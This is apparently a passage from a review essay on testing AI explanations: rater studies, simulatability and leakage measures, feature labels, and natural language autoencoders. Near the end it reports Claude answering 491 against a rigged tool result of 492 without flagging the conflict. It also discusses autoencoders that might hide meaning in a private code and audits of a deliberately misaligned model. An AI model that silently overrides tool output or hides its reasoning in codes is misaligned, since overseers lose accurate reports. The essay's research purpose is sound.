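The drawback is time. Gottweis and colleagues note that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate, which is why they turned to a question whose answer they already had. Claims about circuits are far quicker to test. In one run, Haklay's agent concluded that a head in the GPT-2 circuit responds to human names but not to companies. A team could turn this into predictions about new sentences, seal them, and then disable the head to see where the model's answers change. Comparing these predictions with ones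 derived from the published label and from an explanation of some other head would show how much the agent's explanation adds.

A study of liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, using the AI co-scientist comes close to this design. In *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Dolan (2025) reports that the system identified drug candidates and proposed several targets that affect how genes are switched on and off. The researchers then tested drugs against those targets on small, lab-grown models of the human liver, and some of the drugs reduced the scarring.

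The proposals came before the measurements, so the liver-scarring case is stronger evidence of useful prediction than the phage case. It counts as a sealed test only if the people measuring the scarring don't know which drugs the system chose. The number of successes also means little without a comparison, because researchers already know of many drugs that act on gene switching, and some of them might reduce scarring no matter who picked them. A stronger test would mix the system's choices with an equal number from liver specialists and some drawn at random from the same class, and reveal how each drug was chosen only after the laboratory had recorded every result.

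## Do human ratings of model explanations show that the explanations are true?

Researchers can test an explanation of a circuit by running new experiments on the model, but they never test many other explanations this way. When a language model gives a reason for its answer, researchers often just ask people whether the reason is good. These ratings measure how plausible the reason is, but not how faithfully it describes what led the model to its answer.

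Suppose two models read the same film review, and both call it negative and explain that "the acting was terrible". One model relied on that sentence in the review. The other relied on the review's length, because long reviews in its training data were mostly negative. It had separately learned to write the kind of reason that people give. A rater sees the same review, answer and explanation in both cases, so even a careful rater has no basis for rating the true explanation higher than the false one.

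The second model is realistic. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that developers often train models to explain themselves using explanations that people wrote, which makes the output sound human but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. They worry most about settings such as criminal courts. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing reason, may assume that the system based its prediction on that reason. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there.

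### Raters who see the model's answer

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained Google's WT5, an early language model of this kind, to give a label followed by a reason. One of its tasks was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Given one sentence about a person getting ready to bowl and another about a person napping on a couch, WT5 answered "contradiction" and explained that nobody can do both at the same time.

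To evaluate such reasons, the researchers showed crowd workers the input, WT5's label and its explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. Five people rated each of 100 examples per task, and an explanation passed if most of them approved. The researchers put the human explanations from each dataset through the same procedure:

| Task | Human explanations that passed | WT5 explanations that passed |
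|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 78% | 90% |
| Everyday questions | 16% | 30% |
| Film reviews | 99% | 94% |
| Questions about a passage | 51% | 50% |

Narang and colleagues suggest that WT5 explains these examples at a human or superhuman level. The raters were clearly paying some attention. They passed only 16% of the human explanations in the dataset of everyday questions, where many explanations are nonsense. One, for example, gives "health complications" as the reason that a printer is what you fill with ink.

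But the raters judged whether a reason fitted the label, not whether it produced the label. Nobody can bowl and nap at once, regardless of how WT5 chose its label. If the model had only learned that sentences about napping usually went with "contradiction" in its training data, raters would have approved of its explanation just as much. The accurate explanation in that case, "the second sentence mentions napping", would probably have been rated lower. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could make up a reason that sounds sensible.

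### How much raters accept by default

A high approval rate also means less if raters tend to approve whatever they see. In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured this tendency for answers. They showed 354 untrained raters a question, a passage from Wikipedia and a highlighted answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Half of the 100 answers were wrong, and the researchers told the raters that the system was wrong about half the time. The raters still marked about 71% of the answers as correct.

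One group saw only the highlighted answer. A second also saw the sentence containing it highlighted. A third saw a full QED explanation, which adds links between phrases in the question and phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing.

| What raters saw with the answer | Answers marked correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 73.1% | 90.4% | about 45% |
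| The sentence containing the answer | 72.6% | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| A full explanation | 70.5% | 90.6% | 49.7% |

The explanations did not cause this leniency, since raters approved most often without them. Lamm and colleagues call it confirmation bias. Some of it may also reflect the difficulty of the task, because the wrong answers were real mistakes by a strong system and many were hard to spot. Raters who knew the error rate did not adjust their verdicts to match it. A team that reports 90% approval therefore needs to measure how often the same raters approve bad material, for example by mixing in explanations from other cases.

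The full explanations helped raters catch about five more wrong answers in every hundred. The researchers had added these explanations by hand, to imitate a model that reasons this way, but told the raters that the system used the highlighted information. The explanations were useful even though they did not describe how the system had produced its answers.

### Predicting what the model will do

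Asking people to use an explanation is a more demanding test than asking whether they like it. If an explanation helps someone understand a model, they should be able to predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this simulatability.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of simulation test with 32 students. In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output for a changed version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

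In earlier studies, people predicted the model's output for the same input that the explanation described, and many explanations reveal that output. Hase and Bansal used different inputs for the explanations and the tests. They also included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so that students could not succeed just by working out the right answer. Practice may still have improved the second set of predictions, because every student made them after a second look at the material.

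The students predicted two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that estimated from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The study compared five types of explanation:

- LIME lists the features that mattered most near one input, with weights.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes.
- The prototype method shows a similar known case.
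- The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- The composite method combines the other four.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". The gains below are changes in prediction accuracy, in percentage points, over both tests:

| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Gain, reviews | Rating, income | Gain, income |
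|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

Students rated LIME highest for both models, but it clearly helped with only one. They gave the composite explanations the second-highest rating for the income model but learned almost nothing from them. Across individual answers, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. These ranges allow for a modest link between ratings and usefulness, as Hase and Bansal say, but a team could not safely use one in place of the other.

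The gains are also uncertain. Their confidence intervals extend roughly 9 to 13 points on either side of the estimates, and only LIME's gain on incomes is statistically significant in the table. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same responses by type of test, the prototype method showed a significant gain of 9.5 points on the counterfactual test. That makes two significant results among 20 estimates, and chance alone would produce one on average.

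One example from the study shows that an explanation can be accurate without helping people predict the model's output. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and made other changes, and the model switched to negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no basis for a prediction. With the various explanations available, students got 7 of 13 predictions right.

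Some students in the forward test found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduced this problem by alternating between study and test.

An explanation can greatly improve people's predictions of a model's decisions and still be unfaithful. Suppose a bank's model rejects loan applications by postcode, but its explanations always cite low income. If poorer applicants live in the postcodes it rejects, people who believe the explanations will predict its decisions quite well. A counterfactual test could expose the mistake by raising an applicant's income without changing the postcode, but a forward test on ordinary applications probably would not. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests of this kind assume that two models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way, and the bank's model violates that assumption.

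### Explanations that give the answer away

A prediction test can also succeed trivially, because the explanation gives away the answer. One model was asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and it explained its answer by writing that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who reads this can tell the model chose "exhaustion", but learns very little about why. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage.

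Separating explained inputs from test inputs prevents leakage, but it is less practical for free-text explanations, which usually apply only to the question being answered. Leakage is also normal in human speech, since people tend to mention a conclusion while justifying it. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in a set of everyday questions and about 97% in a set of sentence comparisons. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, but they want to know what an explanation adds beyond the leaked answer.

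Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), uses a language model in place of the person who makes the predictions. For each case, this simulator predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain for one case is 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Then

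LAS = ½ × (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in non-leaking cases)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5 points. The raw gain is (80 × 35 − 20 × 5) / 100, or 27 points. LAS is (35 − 5) / 2, or 15 points. It is hard to see from the raw gain that the non-leaking explanations mislead the simulator. LAS reflects this more clearly because it gives those 20 explanations as much weight as the other 80.

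The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On the everyday questions, the simulator correctly predicted 92.3% of one model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given people's explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

LAS reduces the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it. When an explanation leaks the answer, the simulator can usually get the answer from it, so the gain depends mostly on how often the simulator would have failed without the explanation. If the simulator would have been right 65% of the time anyway, all 35 points in the example could come from explanations that restate the answer.

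The few explanations that do not leak can also dominate the score. If 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking one counts about 32 times as much as each leaking one, so sorting mistakes matter. Three of the researchers repeated the simulator's task on 600 cases and could recover the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classed as non-leaking.

A good LAS also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Hase and colleagues tested two versions of the same type of model on the sentence comparisons. One wrote its explanation after seeing its own answer and had a LAS of 4.3, the same as the human explanations. The other wrote its explanation without seeing its answer and had a LAS of −15.8. An explanation written to fit a known answer is therefore easier to use for prediction, but it may have played no part in producing that answer.

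The researchers also collected 902 ratings from crowd workers, who scored explanations from four models and from people on a five-point scale. The explanations were unlabelled and in random order, so the raters did not know the source. Their ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone, although the difference in average rating was only 0.14 points on the everyday questions and 0.19 on the sentence comparisons. Hiding the source keeps raters from favouring human authors, but not from preferring explanations that restate the answer.

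### Testing an explanation on the model itself

Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure tests, which need no rater. If an explanation lists certain words as important, researchers delete them and check whether the model's answer changes. They can also delete everything else and check whether the answer stays the same. But deletion leaves odd fragments of text, and the oddness itself may change the model's answer.

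*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes another test, which suits explanations written in full sentences. Researchers insert a word into the input and look for cases where the answer changes. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted word. In the film-review example, researchers could test the model that relies on length by padding the review without changing its opinion. If the model's answer switched to negative and its explanation still cited the acting, the explanation would be false.

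The results of these tests often differ from human judgments and from one another. The thesis compares several ways of highlighting important words. The type that did best on most measures showed a trade-off between one aspect of faithfulness and agreement with the words people marked. In another of its studies, from 2026, training a model to do better on one test of faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others. A high score on a single test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail in some cases because it simplifies the model, and they argue for measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs.

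### Labels for neurons and learned features

Researchers also write explanations for the parts of a model, and they usually look at a part's behaviour before describing it. A neuron is a single unit whose value is one of the numbers in an activation. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* mentions a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so no short label fits it. To find units that are easier to label, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a larger set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form, in which *x* is the activation, *h* lists the strengths of the features and *x̂* is the reconstructed activation:

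*h* = ReLU(*W*ᴇ*x* + *b*ᴇ) and *x̂* = *W*ᴅ*h* + *b*ᴅ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁

The first term is small when the reconstruction is accurate, and the second is small when most features are zero. λ sets the balance between them.

To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most and describes what they have in common. This is after-the-fact matching: any twenty passages probably have something in common, and a label written to describe it will fit them. Forer's students made the same one-sided check when they compared their personality sketches only with themselves.

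The standard remedy is to test the label on passages that were not used to write it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did this for a model designed so that few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each neuron based on the passages that most strongly activated it. Using only that label, it then had to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing on this blind test would give 50% accuracy. Over 100 neurons, the average accuracy was 86.6% for the sparse model, 66.7% for an ordinary model with equally many neurons and 56.5% for a smaller ordinary model.

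The result depends on which passages the test includes. Suppose that a neuron responds only to the word "Wimbledon" and its label is "sport". The label will score well if the inactive passages are about cookery and tax law, but badly if they are about football. The active passages matter too. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random text with scores on random text alone. The labels did significantly worse on random text alone, though still better than the baseline methods' labels. So a label can describe a feature's strongest responses well but its weaker ones poorly.

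Language models now do most of this testing, and researchers occasionally compare their results with people's. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the procedure on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched 97.3% of the human ones, but the correlation between the resulting scores was 0.74. Both figures are possible if most predictions were easy and the disagreements were concentrated in a few difficult features. This is good evidence that the model can replace human raters, but people and models could still make the same mistakes about what a feature does.

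### Blinded raters and random models

Raters may also favour features found by a method their own team invented. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by using blinded ratings to compare features from a one-layer model with the model's neurons.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar precaution for comparing a new type of autoencoder with the standard one. Five raters judged 150 features from one language model, Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from another, Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and did not know which autoencoder, layer or part of the layer had produced each one. Because of a bug, the raters judged features from Gemma's attention components separately, so they knew where those came from, but they still did not know which type of autoencoder had produced them.

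This kind of blinding makes the comparison between methods fair, but it cannot show that either method has found something the model learned. Raters might see meaningful patterns in the features of any network that processes text.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. In many settings, the features received automated labelling scores similar to those of features from trained models. This held over a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights.

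One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. The word "the" produces the same numbers every time it enters the network, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever "the" appears. The label "the word *the*" is correct and passes the test on new passages, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training taught the model this feature.

Random models therefore provide a second baseline, in addition to random guessing. In the test from *Sparse Transformer*, a useless label scores 50%, but accurate labels for a model that has learned nothing could score much higher. If labels scored 87% on a trained model and 84% on a random one, only the 3-point difference would be evidence of learning, and even that might be noise. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful. They recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones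 and measuring how abstract each feature is, since a feature for a single word needs far less learning than one for an idea that many different words can express.

The two precautions deal with separate problems, and a team could combine them by mixing features from a random model into the set that raters score. The raters would then not know which autoencoder produced a feature or whether the underlying model had been trained.

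Neither precaution tests whether a feature affects what the model writes. A feature may be active whenever a text mentions Korea but have no influence on the next word. Anthropic's article notes that researchers can silence or stimulate any neuron and see how the network responds. Doing the same to a feature would test claims about what it does.

### Explanations that only have to help the reader

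In many cases readers don't need a faithful explanation. A student who asks why two sentences contradict each other wants a reason that holds up, regardless of how the model found it. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and faithfulness are useful for different purposes, but they object to researchers who measure one and claim the other.

Explanations can also help people decide whether to believe an answer. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 470 questions about passages of text, half of which its system had answered wrongly. One group of raters saw only the passage and the answer, a second also saw highlighted evidence, and a third saw the highlights with notes explaining whom or what words like "she" and "this" referred to. The first group took a median of 322 seconds to judge a set of five questions. The second group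 was about 21 seconds faster than the first, and the third about 36 seconds faster.

Accuracy also improved. By the study's estimates, a rater who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 75% of the time with highlights and 73% with highlights and notes, though the difference between these two was not significant. Because half the answers were wrong, raters could not improve just by trusting the system more. Cai and colleagues found that most LLM judges accepted more wrong answers when an explanation came with them, and using half wrong answers guards against that effect.

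*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a 2026 study of people who checked an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. With or without a written explanation, they generally considered the underlying evidence the most reliable source. A system may therefore help people check its verdicts more by quoting its sources than by describing its reasoning.

Ratings alone are weak evidence even for these modest aims, because the students in Hase and Bansal's study could not reliably tell which explanations helped them. A team that wants to help readers should measure how quickly and accurately those readers work, and the test should include enough wrong model answers to show whether readers trust the model when they shouldn't.

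Explanations can succeed on that measure without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights would misrepresent the system's reasoning, because it chose them at random.

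## Can a blind reader recover anything from text that describes a model's activations?

A feature's label describes one part of a model. Researchers can also try to describe everything in an activation at once, but they have no correct description to check the result against. In 2026 several teams gave such descriptions to blind readers, who did not see the text the model was processing. The descriptions came from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a method Anthropic published in May of that year. The readers recovered a lot of correct information, even though the text did not support most of the individual claims they read.

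### How a natural language autoencoder learns

An NLA consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call them the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in a place where a word would normally go, and writes a description *z* of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only *z* and outputs its own list of numbers, AR(*z*). Training reduces the average of

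‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

which is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to come closer next time. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to smaller errors. On a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

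This error can be low even if the description is false or unreadable. Without initial training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read the text leading up to each activation and described what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. NLAs therefore write in a plausible style from the start.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced Claude's guesses with implausible statements. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the others, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This can happen because the verbalizer's text only has to be something the reconstructor can decode. If the verbalizer wrote "naval battle" whenever the text was about cooking, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild a cooking activation from those words.

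Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The model that reconstructs activations from the descriptions did only slightly worse, so a code hidden in the exact wording is unlikely. But a code that used "naval battle" to mean something else would survive translation. A reader who took no part in the training would expose such a code, because they would answer questions about the text as if it described a battle.

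### False details that keep the right theme

NLAs often invent details about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of passages, then used a smaller Claude model to split each description into claims and check them against the passage. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a reference to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of a Korean dynasty, which the passage never mentions.

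Counting this as a hit is after-the-fact matching. A reader who can see the passage can easily do so, because the annals are a Korean historical record and the description seems to get only the name wrong. But the same reader might have been just as impressed if the description had named a king or a palace from that dynasty.

A blind reader can't make this allowance. Asked for the topic and the work the passage cites, they would correctly answer Korean history for the first but wrongly answer "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" for the second. Asking both questions scores theme and detail separately, while an overall impression mixes them together.

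Training does little to remove such errors. Denamganaï found an average angle of about 22 degrees between real activations and those rebuilt from an NLA's descriptions. Falsifying a single claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", increased the angle by only 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording a description while keeping every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The training error therefore penalises unusual phrasing more than a wrong detail.

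Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes and to trust claims more when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They found that recurring claims were more often true. Recurrence is still weak evidence, because neighbouring activations share a theme and could lead the verbalizer to produce the same false claim.

### Three judges who see different things

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separate what a description conveys from whether its claims are right. They use the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges and restrict what it sees in each role:

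| Judge | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The description, a question and the possible answers | Which answer is right |
| Source support | The description and the source text | Whether the source supports each claim |
| Writing | The description | Where it is unclear, inconsistent or repetitive |

The utility judge is the blind reader. It answers 12 kinds of question about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment, tense or language. Each kind has 112 texts and between 2 and 14 possible answers. For another 500 documents, the judge has to pick the true continuation from ten candidates. It also predicts whether the model answered a user, refused or asked for clarification.

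The source-support judge splits the description into separate claims. A claim is supported if the source states or implies it, contradicted if the source conflicts with it, and unsupported otherwise. The judge must quote the evidence to call a claim supported or contradicted.

Anthropic has released NLAs for four open models. Lek and colleagues report these results for them:

| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
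|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Random guessing would score 10% on the continuations, so the descriptions do carry information about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar accuracy for Claude models. In their tests, scores rose during training, but Opus 4.6's accuracy on questions about the text rose only from 83% to 86%. Most of that ability was already present after the preparatory training on Claude's summaries.

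### Why the answers are mostly right and the claims mostly wrong

One source reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description of its last activation gives a man's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, so the source-support judge counts three contradicted claims. But a blind reader can tell from any of these false claims that the text gives somebody's real name, and could easily choose that topic over football or tax law.

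A reader may also need little more than the theme to pick the right continuation. If the nine wrong candidates come from unrelated documents, a reader who knows the text is about a musician's name can probably reject most of them.

The two judges also use different parts of the description. NLAs often predict what the text will say next, which helps a reader choose the continuation. The source-support judge ignores predictions because the source ends before the predicted text begins. A description could therefore predict the next sentence perfectly and still have every assessed claim marked false.

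The rates of unsupported claims also depend on the source text. The source about Jonn Hart has 12 words, while a description can have around 100, so the description will almost inevitably contain claims that are not in the source. Longer sources might support more of the claims. Lek and colleagues used automated judges throughout, which could also have raised the rates if the judges were too strict about what a text implies.

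The evidence is mixed on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models with the same method, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as the rebuilt activations improved.

### Closely related decoys

To find out whether the descriptions convey more than the theme, Lek and colleagues built 658 pairs of similar texts. For each pair, they wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" share every word, but give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" The utility judge answers the question about Alice's text twice, once from the description of that text and once from the description of the other, which serves as a decoy. The score is

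log [ *p*(right answer | own description) / *p*(right answer | decoy) ]

where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. A description that says only that someone lent a book scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well. A description that names the lender scores above zero.

In the newly trained NLAs, the average score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 at the start of training to between 1.2 and 2.4. Most of this came from the decoys, which pushed the judge towards the wrong answer. This is a result of the design, not a flaw in the measure. Each decoy is also the proper description of the other text, so an informative decoy should point to the wrong answer. Suppose the judge is always 80% sure of the right answer when it reads the proper description. It then gives that answer 20% when it reads the decoy, and the score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. The proper description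 contributes 0.47 of this by raising the judge's confidence from 50% to 80%, and the decoy contributes 0.92 by lowering it from 50% to 20%.

Without any description, the judge was at chance (50%). Late in training, the proper description produced a gain of 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the model, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 68% to 82%. At the start of training, the equivalent range was 60% to 67%. A blind reader therefore recovers some specific details, but much less reliably than the 97% to 99% accuracy on continuations might suggest.

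Teams that try to reduce the false claims also need these decoys. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded an NLA for true claims throughout its training. It made fewer false claims, but its descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards, an ordinary NLA's description included invented links to universities in Berkeley and Chicago. The description from the NLA trained for accuracy mentioned an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting". Like the statements in Forer's personality sketch, this description is hard to fault and would fit many other cases. When Bazzani and Mossing limited the reward to a short final phase of training, accuracy still improved and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer.

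Lek and colleagues changed the training error instead. Their Flow-NLA rewards a description for narrowing the range of activations that could lie behind it, rather than for leading to one best guess. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, which was still a majority. Accuracy on questions about the text stayed within about one percentage point. Together, these results show that the descriptions had not simply become less informative.

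### What a reader could learn from the source text alone

The utility judge could, in principle, have gotten all its correct answers so far from the source text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* raised this objection in 2025 against two older methods. Both insert activations from one model into a second model, which then answers questions about them. LIT trains the second model for this task and gives it activations for every word of the input. Patchscopes usually needs no training and inserts the activation for a single word. The paper calls information privileged if people can get it only by looking inside the first model.

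In one kind of test, the input mentions a country and the question asks for its currency. The researchers compared both methods with an ordinary copy of the model that received the question and the input text but no activations. These are the average accuracies over six such tasks:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

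Neither method beat the plain copy on average, although Patchscopes had more chances to succeed. It produced one output for each layer of the model and counted as correct if any of them contained the answer.

The model that writes the answers can also rely on its own knowledge. To test this, the researchers invented people and taught the target model facts about them. When a person's name hinted at their country, LIT named the country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer hinted at the country, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The target model had learned the shuffled facts, but LIT apparently kept guessing from the names.

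In the reverse test, the researchers taught entirely fictional facts to the model that writes the answers. LIT then averaged 24% over six questions when the target model had also learned such facts, and 27% when it had not. Some of this accuracy is luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But a method that reports what the target model has learned should score much lower when the target model has not learned the facts.

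These results need an input-only baseline, in which the same reader answers the same questions from the source text without a description. A third condition, with both the text and the description, is also useful. Suppose a reader gets 95% right with the text, 84% with the description and 95% with both. The description contains information, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the text, as people who audit a model usually do. Label leakage creates a similar problem for explanations of answers.

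Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score highly on all their tests of this kind. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, which doesn't require that model as a baseline. Lek and colleagues' results also support comparisons between NLAs, but they don't show that an NLA is more useful than reading the text.

Bazzani and Mossing ran the baseline in work for an Anthropic fellowship programme. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess a blogger's age, the period when a book was written and the native language of a student writing in English. With almost all 32 phrasings of the questions, Qwen was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with the text alone.

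The result for Qwen suggests that its activations contain information it does not report when asked. But Qwen read the text only once and received 32 to 64 descriptions of each document, so repetition may have helped. The verbalizer was also trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to pick up such clues. A fairer baseline would train a copy of Qwen on the same summaries, give it the text instead of the activation, and have it write the same number of descriptions. The result for Opus shows that the baseline also depends on the reader. An auditor with a stronger model could skip the descriptions and do better on these questions.

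### Support in the source and truth about the model

Even a claim that the source fully supports may be false about the model. In one of the Anthropic case studies, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The team had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 and relied on that figure. Someone reading the transcript can confirm both numbers but can't tell which calculation Claude used. For this reason, the source-support judge leaves out claims about hidden computation.

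Mistakes about the source text can also reflect something real in the model. For example, a model that reads about Korean records may well associate them with the royal annals. A description that says the text mentions the annals is wrong about the text but could still reflect that association. The rates of 76% to 93% therefore measure errors about the source text, and the error rate for claims about the model could be higher or lower.

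Claims about a model's computation need evidence from outside the description. For the arithmetic problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs, a separate technique that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs also indicated that Claude had calculated the answer in advance and gave that answer more weight than the tool's result.

The team also tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, Claude was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and changed other words to match. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the real activation. Claude switched to "mouse" or "house", though the method succeeded only about half the time.

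Adding anything related to mice might have made Claude write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. A hidden instruction rewarded even numbers, so Claude tended to give one when asked for an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave more odd numbers than after a random change of the same kind. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it is better evidence that the description had captured something Claude was using. But the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

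Other descriptions led to predictions about the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The team suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This is good evidence for that hypothesis, but without a count of the hypotheses that weren't confirmed, it doesn't show how often such hypotheses are right.

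In a larger test, AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data. Claude graded the agents' reports with a rubric that the researchers had adjusted after grading 22 reports by hand. One change gave more credit for evidence from inside the model. The researchers then froze the rubric and applied it to every run. The new rule may be fairer, but it favours agents whose tools provide such evidence, so scores under the old rubric would be a useful comparison.

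Predicting behaviour is a stricter test, because anyone can check the outcome. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected claims that an edit to a prompt would change how often a model did something. The researchers ran each edit and counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved by 15 or less. Even the false claims were plausible, since an AI investigator had judged each of them worth testing. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs did not improve these predictions over a baseline that used only the transcript.

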